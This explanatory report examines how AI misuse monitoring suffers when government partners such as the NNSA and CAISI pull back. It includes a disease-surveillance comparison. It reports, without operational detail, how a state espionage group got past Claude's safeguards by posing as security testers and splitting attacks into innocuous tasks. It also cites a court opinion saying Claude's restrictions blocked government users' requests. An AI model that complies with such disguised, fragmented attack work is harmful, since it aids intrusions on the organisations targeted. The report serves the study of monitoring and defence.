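# What happens to AI misuse monitoring when government partners withdraw

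## What AI misuse monitoring is and what governments contribute

AI misuse monitoring is the work of finding, investigating and stopping harmful use of AI models. The companies that run the models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do most of it because the conversations pass through their servers and outsiders normally cannot see them. They look for hackers who want a model to write or run attack code, fraud rings, state propagandists, and the much rarer people who want help with a biological or nuclear weapon.

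A "government partner" here is any public body that gives AI companies expertise, tips, testing, legal protection or money for misuse monitoring, and "withdrawal" is the loss of that help, whatever the cause. Since January 2025 the US government has pulled back from some of these arrangements and expanded others. How much a withdrawal matters depends on which stage of monitoring the help supported, so this section begins with how monitoring works.

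### From a flagged conversation to a published report

Monitoring starts with classifiers, automatic systems that sort conversations into concerning and harmless, because a service with hundreds of millions of users has too many conversations for staff to read. Misuse is rare, so most of the conversations a classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches nine in ten of those while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations, it would flag 90 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would deserve action.

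That is why human investigators take over at this point. They look at the whole account, including what else its owner asked for, over how many days, and whether other accounts behave the same way. If they find misuse, the company closes the account. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy, and it found them through both automated safeguards and human investigation.

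A ban is a fairly weak remedy by itself. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a campaign against European political parties and media for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that give a paying customer's software access to the model. Such an attacker looks like the customer to Anthropic, and disabling the key also cuts off the customer.

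OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay on one AI model. Companies therefore pass each other indicators, meaning specific signs of misuse such as an account detail, a phrase pattern or a technique. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a Cambodia-based operation that was using ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI then shared further signals with industry partners and authorities. WhatsApp, a private company, served here as a detection channel, meaning an independent way for a threat to come to light.

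Companies refer serious cases to the authorities, who have powers that companies lack, such as arresting people and seizing servers. Companies also publish threat reports, as OpenAI has done since early 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). Other companies can search their own logs for the patterns in these reports. But the reports are a poor guide to how much misuse there is, since Anthropic picks the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical.

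What the investigators learn goes back into the classifiers, and the cycle starts again.

### A worked case: the espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Investigators traced it to a group that they labelled GTG-1002 and judged, with high confidence, to be working for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which included scanning networks, writing exploit code, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data by intelligence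 value.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked ordinary on its own, which makes an attack hard to detect for any classifier that judges one request at a time. The group was eventually exposed by its sustained activity, which reached thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second.

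Over the next ten days the investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. They used Claude heavily to analyse the data. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. It published the case on November 13, two months after detection, and the next day corrected its web summary, where it had first put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second.

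Government authorities became involved after Anthropic had found the attackers. Anthropic does not name the authorities or describe anything they gave in return, and it mentions no outside tip. The case is decent evidence for the view that misuse monitoring can do without government partners, since a private company, on its own, caught what it believes was a state espionage service and shut it out in ten days.

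The case is limited evidence. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay, the time from the start of a campaign to its discovery. An early warning from an agency already watching the group might have shortened that delay, but there may have been no such warning to give. Anthropic also acknowledges that it sees only what people do with Claude. Finally, the case concerns hacking, a field in which private firms have deep expertise of their own, and they should not be expected to have the same expertise in nuclear weapons design.

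In any case, by September 2026 the technique had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals.

### What governments supply

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the private sector lacks both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage the gravest risks from AI. The claim about incentives is debatable, given how much AI companies now spend on the problem, but the lack of expertise is harder to dispute. Expertise is the first of the five things that governments contribute.

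Government expertise matters most where the dangerous knowledge is classified. A company that wants to block help with nuclear weapons has to know which questions suggest that someone is working on one, and the people who know are not allowed to explain. They can, however, help build or check the classifier, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did with Anthropic. An executive order of June 2, 2026 also calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Defense One (2026) reported that the order gave the White House science office, the standards institute NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others 60 days to set it up. The government itself is short of people with the necessary expertise. The US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had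 hired ten people by late May.

Tips are threat intelligence, meaning information on who is attacking or misusing a system, how they do it, and how others can recognise them. An agency that follows a hacking group through its own sources could tell an AI company which accounts to look at. Public examples are scarce. In the espionage and scam cases, the companies describe passing information to the authorities, and intelligence agencies have reasons not to disclose anything they send to companies. The nearest current example is a clearinghouse in the same June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, through which the government, the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure are to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The clearinghouse warns companies about vulnerabilities but does not identify the people who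 exploit them. Experts consulted for the US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named insufficient data sharing among the key challenges for cyber defenders.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles testing. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of leading developers it has agreements with to five. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that these have since been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These tests are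 part of misuse monitoring because they measure what a misuser could get from a model if every safeguard failed. Companies can use the results to decide where their classifiers need to be strict and where they can be more lenient.

One easily overlooked government contribution is legal protection for companies that share information. A company that passes a suspect's account details to a competitor or to the police takes a legal risk, because the user may sue and regulators may question why rivals are exchanging customer data. The usual American example of such protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law), which Congress passed to shield companies that share cyber-threat data.

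AI companies pay for their own investigators, and government money mostly pays for the government's side of the partnership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that a fuller version of CAISI would cost up to $84 million.

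### Five forms of withdrawal

A government partner can stop contributing in at least five ways, and they leave different things behind.

- A budget cut removes the staff and keeps the permission. If someone else pays, the same people can often go on with the same work.
- An order to stop does the reverse. Officials may still have their salaries, their clearances and the companies' phone numbers, and may not use them. It can also take effect within a day. On his first day in office in January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and to report on those with potential military uses.
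- A law can lapse, as the 2015 sharing law could because Congress gave it an expiry date. Nobody has to decide anything; legislators only have to fail to agree in time. On the other hand everyone can see the date coming.
- A court ruling can bind an agency that wants to continue. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana barred a number of agencies and officials from pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts. The Supreme Court threw the case out in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so for about a year officials had to plan around an order that did not survive, even though higher courts had narrowed and then suspended it along the way.
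- An end to publication is the least visible. The partner keeps working and the companies it works with may notice no difference, while smaller developers, researchers and other governments lose their view of the results. CAISI's halt to its public reports is of this kind.

Restoring government help takes an appropriation after a budget cut, a signature after an order, and a vote, an appeal or an editorial decision in the other cases. A company that wants to know how long it will be without that help can start by identifying which of these it is waiting for.

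### How things stood in December 2026

US policy has included both withdrawal and renewed involvement. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, published in May 2026, described an administration that had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety measures and was now preparing to vet new models before release, because models had become so good at finding security flaws. Around March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting the company, but by May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

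CAISI shows both tendencies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics or the industry's wishes will influence the findings. Others think that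 closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, a reasonable hope for an office with $10 million. The testing agreements stand so far, but outsiders can no longer use published reports to check whether the testers' judgement stays independent.

The other new body is the White House task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force had adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, and had commissioned a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models themselves. The cyber and biosecurity parts bear directly on misuse. *White House AI task force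 faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) pointed out that CISA, the agency with the most practice working with companies on cyber threats, is absent from the project. The June order had given CISA a role in the classified benchmarking.

In early December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates with the task force. Each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). None of the dated items commits the government to supply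 expertise or tips, so they do little to replace a partner that leaves. The government has not made all of its own plans public either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

### How far the comparison with disease surveillance goes

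AI companies have worked with government partners for only a few years, so there is little record of what happens when one withdraws. Disease surveillance has a longer record and faces similar problems. Outbreaks and misuse campaigns both start unnoticed and grow until someone detects them, so delay allows more harm. The work is also easy to cut in both fields, because nobody can point to the epidemic or intrusion that it prevented.

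The comparison with disease surveillance fails in two ways. First, misusers can check whether they have been detected and adapt deliberately, which viruses can't do. One espionage group that Anthropic linked to Russia in its September 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Cyber-threat sharing is a better guide on this point because its adversaries also adapt. Second, public health agencies often collect case reports themselves, so cutting an agency can end the counting. An AI company keeps its logs and classifiers when a government partner leaves, but it loses outside knowledge of what to look for and may take a long time to find out which threats it is missing.

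## Listing what is lost when a government partner leaves

An AI company can identify what it would lose if a government partner left by listing each function the partner performs, preferably while the partner is still available to correct the list. For each function, the company records who else could do the work, how long monitoring can run without it, and which laws or secrecy rules would hinder a replacement.

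The table's rows should list functions rather than agencies, because one agency often does several jobs and some of them can lapse for a year before anyone suffers. The "who else" column should name a particular organisation that somebody has already asked. The time limit will be a guess, but it still sets a date on which to check. The column for law and secrecy matters most when the partner's knowledge is classified, since the company can't simply hire another supplier.

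Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA, the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, is a well-documented but difficult case.

### What the NNSA did for Anthropic

The formal partnership dates from February 2024. That April, NNSA staff began to "red-team" Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it give dangerous answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The tests needed that setting because a weapons expert's questions can themselves reveal secrets. The pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

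Anthropic had no nuclear-risk tests of its own to fall back on, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document released with the model in February. The document adds that the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic learned roughly how worried to be about a model but had to take the reasons on trust.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish talk of building a nuclear weapon from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier. Anthropic said the harder problem was checking that the classifier worked. Because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested it on synthetic data. Anthropic used example prompts from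 the NNSA to generate more, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, with 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing. It caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. With 300 prompts, there would be about 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about eleven, and about 80 harmless ones. Eighty is a small sample for concluding that false alarms never happen, because a classifier that wrongly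 flagged 3 per cent of harmless nuclear conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in eleven.

The classifier produced false alarms in live use. Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, and when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was switched on. That is a fair blind test, though people paid to write alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than someone trying to hide a real weapons project.

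### The inventory, filled in

If Anthropic had drawn up an inventory of this partnership in January 2026, it might have looked like the table below. The durations are rough judgements.

| What the NNSA did | Who else could do it | How long monitoring runs without it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested new Claude models for help with nuclear weapons | Other Energy Department experts; CAISI, but only with their help | Until the next clearly more capable model | Weapons design is secret by law, and testers need clearances |
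| Supplied the list of indicators | Retired weapons scientists and non-proliferation scholars, from open sources | A year or more, since weapons physics changes slowly | Only the government can decide which classified indicators are safe to share |
| Checked the classifier's labels on test prompts | Anthropic's staff for obvious cases, outside experts for some of the rest | Until Anthropic retrains the classifier or users change tactics | Experts can't always explain a classified reason, and Anthropic must protect user data |
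| Gave access to a top-secret test environment | Another agency with a secure cloud | As long as the testing row | A company needs a government sponsor to handle classified data |
| Offered other AI companies the same help | The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, for the method | Indefinitely, as far as Claude is concerned | The NNSA's terms for sharing its list |

The substitutes in the second column offer less protection than they appear to, because nearly all the real ones belong to the same government. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in its summary of CAISI's mandate, which also has the centre coordinate with the Energy Department. For nuclear questions, CAISI would therefore probably turn to the same experts. An order to all federal agencies can thus remove the partner and its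 substitutes on the same day. Britain and France have their own weapons scientists, but they also have secrecy laws, and one of those governments would have to be willing to do the work. In cybersecurity, a company that lost its government partner could hire a private firm.

The classified computing environment is probably the easiest item to replace, while cleared experts with time to test a commercial chatbot are harder to find. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons design.

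Some critics doubt that anything in the table is worth replacing. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise about nuclear weapons as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is good for leaks of classified facts but weaker for a model that helps someone assemble published physics, engineering and purchasing advice into a workable plan, a kind of help that improves as models do. If Khlaaf is right, Anthropic loses little when the NNSA leaves. The NNSA's testers are best placed to judge whether she is right, but their results are secret.

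### The order of February 2026 and the court cases

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute was about military use, not nuclear testing. Anthropic, which held one of four Pentagon deals worth up to $200 million each, wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on access for every lawful purpose. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Anthropic complained the proposed compromise wording would let the Pentagon disregard those safeguards "at will". Also on February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon made the label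 formal on March 5.

The government's case is better than the president's post calling Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" might suggest. According to a court opinion described in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation. Justice Department lawyers added that an AI model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like a piece of hardware. A military that cannot inspect a product has some reason to worry about a supplier that decides what the product will refuse to do. Anthropic replied that it had stated its terms openly and that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

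Anthropic filed cases in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's label and the president's directive to agencies. On August 27 she ruled for the company. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she wrote that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

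On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and that balancing such risks is a job for the president and his defence secretary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data from it, and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

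### What became of the nuclear work

The only official statement came a week after the order, when an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither the department nor Anthropic has announced what the review concluded or whether NNSA experts have tested a Claude model since.

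Even the notice period is unclear. O'Brien and Toropin reported that most agencies had to stop using Claude at once and that only the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Salem and Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) applied the six months to agencies generally. The NNSA would have had time for an orderly handover only under the second account.

The NNSA was probably free to carry on from late March, since Judge Lin had blocked the directive that applied to it. But blocking an order to stop work does not require anyone to resume it, and officials who have just watched the president denounce a company may decide to wait. The label that survived in Washington bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The NNSA belongs to a different department, but contractors run its weapons laboratories, and those that also work for the Pentagon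 have a reason to be careful.

Anthropic's own documents are weaker evidence than they first appear. The February card, published before the order, has a section on nuclear and radiological risk that describes the partnership as ongoing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, has sections on chemical and biological risk but none on nuclear risk. The missing section doesn't establish that the testing stopped in between.

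The lack of a nuclear section in the April card does not show that the NNSA had stopped testing, because in February 2026 Anthropic also adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that govern which dangers it tests for before a release. The old threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The weapons evaluations in the April card follow two threat models from the new policy, both about chemical and biological weapons only, so the card would probably have had no nuclear section even if NNSA staff had still been testing the model. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic thanked outside testers, "including government organizations", for work on areas that included "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). That could mean that the NNSA was still involved, that another government was, or that somebody used the familiar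 abbreviation out of habit.

Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the date the NNSA last tested one of its models. It has already published the month the partnership began, so the test date would be unlikely to reveal a secret.

### What keeps working and what decays

Even if, in the worst case, the NNSA has had nothing to do with Claude since February 2026, Anthropic would still have a working classifier. It would also have the NNSA's indicators, unless the agreement requires it to return them. The signs that distinguish someone who wants to build a bomb from a student of reactor physics will be much the same next year.

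However, the classifier becomes less suited to the people it monitors. Users learn what triggers a refusal or a ban, and they rephrase, switch languages, or split a project into pieces that each look like coursework. The espionage group of September 2025 split up its hacking in a similar way. The models also change. The NNSA's guidance is based on what Claude could do when its staff tested it, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier. A question that was harmless to answer when the model could offer only textbook generalities may not be harmless when it can do the engineering. This is why the testing row has the shortest limit in the table. If the NNSA did stop, Anthropic passed that limit in April.

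Anthropic will notice only some of this decay. When the classifier raises a false alarm, a reviewer or another tool checks the conversation and catches the mistake, which is how Anthropic dealt with the Middle East conversations without the NNSA's help. Nobody checks a conversation that the classifier fails to flag. Anthropic's red-teamers can search for these misses, but only by trying things they know to be suspicious, and an NNSA physicist can try things that are suspicious for reasons they don't know about. Losing the partner therefore most weakens the detection of misses, which are the errors Anthropic is worst at finding by itself, and the number of flags could stay level or even fall while this happens.

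Anthropic still has the test prompts whose labels the NNSA checked, and it can use them as a partial remedy at almost no cost. If it keeps them out of the classifier's training and reruns them after every change to the classifier or the model, a drop in the score from 94.8 per cent would show that something had broken. A steady score would show only that the classifier still recognises the tricks of 2025. To test for newer tricks, the company needs new prompts from people with weapons knowledge. It could pay retired scientists to write some from open sources, which they would do less well than the NNSA, but that would be better than having no new prompts.

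The inventory should also cover what the company gives the partner, because that may bring the partner back. The NNSA had its own reasons to test Claude. In 2024 Wendin Smith, one of its senior officials, called it a national security imperative to test whether AI can produce nuclear or radiological risks. Other agencies wanted the models for their own work. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to an Anthropic model in June because of the dispute.

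This sort of leverage fades, though. Constantin reported that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest within weeks. Relations with the rest of the administration have improved. On September 2 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", but a day later a senior Pentagon official replied that the label still applied (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A company in this position deals with several partners, so the inventory should list which department controls each row.

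### A partner that stays and goes silent

In June 2026, a week after the president signed his executive order on AI security, officials directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal account from unnamed sources. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing internally and working with other agencies.

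Security is a reasonable argument for leaving details out of reports, or for delaying reports until the company has fixed the problem, but it does not obviously justify a pause in which nothing is published. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wants to do the same, and if the model is good at finding software flaws, the damage could come quickly.

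Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised a similar objection in a June 30 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter in full. Budd accepted that the National Security Agency should have a large role in judging what advanced models can do. But he argued that outside researchers build on open findings, and that CAISI's published work on security holes in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

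CAISI kept publishing some of its work after the directive. Its news page on the site of NIST, its parent institute, lists later reviews of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It also lists a July assessment, conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. CAISI has also continued to publish guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people, which is open for comment until February 2027. The page lists no review of an American model after June. According to Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, CAISI had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study both and publish as appropriate.

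A smaller developer with no testing agreement used to be able to read about weaknesses in other developers' models and check its own for them. For American models, it now has to rely on what the large companies choose to publish. They publish some of what CAISI tells them, but they are hardly neutral about their own results. The February system card for Opus 4.6, for example, has sections on CAISI's biological red-teaming and its cyber assessment. Britain's institute is the other obvious substitute, but it needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

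Newspapers reported the CAISI directive within about a week, because CAISI had been publishing reports and people were waiting for the next one. The NNSA never published its results on Claude, so if it has stopped testing, outsiders have no missing report to notice.

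## Estimating how much later threats will be found

The time limits in the inventory were guesses. For the threat-finding part of a government partner's work, a company can instead estimate the detection delay, or how long a threat runs unnoticed, with and without the partner. Epidemiologists have measured this delay for decades. A recent and much-disputed case is an Ebola outbreak that began in early 2026, about a year after the United States started dismantling its aid agency, and spread for about three months before anyone identified it.

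### The 7-1-7 target

Dozens of countries now judge their outbreak response by the 7-1-7 target. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days after it emerges, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. These actions include sending out investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

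*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries met the detection target in 54 per cent of events, the notification target in 71 per cent and the response target in 49 per cent. They met all three in only 11 events (27 per cent). The median detection delay was six days and the longest was 157. Health workers' failure to suspect the disease was the most common obstacle to detection, much more common than slow laboratories.

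More recent results look better. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers Thailand in 2024 and 2025, where officials detected 85 per cent of events in time and met all three targets for half of them. In Liberia, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, the median delay over 134 events was again six days. That median omits some of the worst delays, because Liberian officials excluded four outbreaks, mainly because laboratories had no reagents and confirmation took too long to fit the framework. An AI company that averages over its closed cases has a similar problem, since it leaves out the campaigns it has yet to find.

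The result also depends on the start date. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye et al., 2026) reports that Uganda met all three targets in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, taking six days to detect it, less than one to notify and two to respond. The paper counts from May 8, when the earliest known patient crossed the border from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the virus had been spreading for months. That is a fair test of Uganda's own system. A company faces the same choice when a campaign moves to its model from a competitor's. It can count from the first malicious conversation on its own service to measure its own monitoring, or from the campaign's true start to see how much time better sharing might have saved.

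An AI company that has found a campaign can trace it back to the first conversation if it still has the logs. This gives the company an advantage over epidemiologists, who have to infer when an outbreak began.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

Congo's government declared the outbreak on May 15. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the common Zaire species of Ebola. Bundibugyo has no approved vaccine or treatment. Both earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks were small, with 131 cases in Uganda in 2007 and 62 in Congo in 2012, according to *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks*. The new outbreak had 246 suspected cases when the government declared it. Think Global Health (2026) calculated that this was five times the size of the West African epidemic when officials announced it in March 2014.

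*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the official timeline. The first known patient, a health worker in Ituri province in the north-east, fell ill on April 24. On May 5 people on social media reported unusual deaths in the Mongbwalu area, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of them the same day. On May 14 the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples, so on this timeline the delay between the first known illness and detection of the virus was 20 days.

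The health worker was almost certainly not the first person infected. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people around Mongbwalu since March 30. In August the WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, said the virus was "ahead of us," as quoted in ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). He said that genetic sequencing dated the start of the outbreak to February, and that clinicians had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

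In June, modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had estimated a similar start date by another method. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) simulated many outbreaks from a single infection and kept those that matched an assumed number of deaths by May 24. Assuming 50 deaths put the first infection around February 19, and assuming 200 put it around January 29. Nobody knew the true number of deaths, so the estimated delay from first infection to declaration ranged from 85 to 106 days, with a wide margin around each figure.

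By December 2, Congo had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 affected health zones. Only the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, with more than 28,600 cases, was larger. Uganda has ended its part of the outbreak, as Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) describes.

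The late discovery probably made the toll much worse. Mooring and colleagues found no evidence that the virus was unusually contagious, and attributed the risk of a very large epidemic mainly to the number of people already infected when the laboratory confirmed it. In *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease*, Matson, Chertow and Munster (2020) reviewed 17 outbreaks of the Zaire species and found that longer delays were associated with longer and larger outbreaks, although war or a weak health service could cause both.

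### Did the aid cuts cause the delay?

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) used to pay for much of the work of finding outbreaks in Congo. Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak*, an NPR report, says the agency helped carry samples from remote areas to laboratories and trained health workers to pack them. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, samples reached Kinshasa late, and some had degraded on the way. The International Rescue Committee, an aid group whose staff might have noticed unusual deaths, covered five health zones in Ituri before the cuts and two afterwards. The CDC heard of the outbreak only on May 14. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, said in Michigan Public's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026) that the agency used to be "like the first or second call".

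del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro (2026), in *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa*, add the money. The three work at ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona. USAID's funding for Congo fell from about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to $715 million in fiscal 2025, and the last quarter brought only $67 million, against an average of about $300 million a quarter the year before. They argue that the steepest cut ran straight into the months of undetected spread. In fact the fiscal year ended in September 2025, four months or more before the virus probably reached its first patient. That doesn't hurt their argument much, since a programme that closed in September would still have been closed in February.

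There are plenty of other suspects:

- The standard field test in Ituri's provincial laboratory cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, so the first samples came back negative.
- Kinshasa is more than 600 miles away, and airlines had cancelled flights.
- Fighting in the province had intensified.
- Early symptoms look like those of malaria. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention blamed a "critically low" level of suspicion among local health workers.
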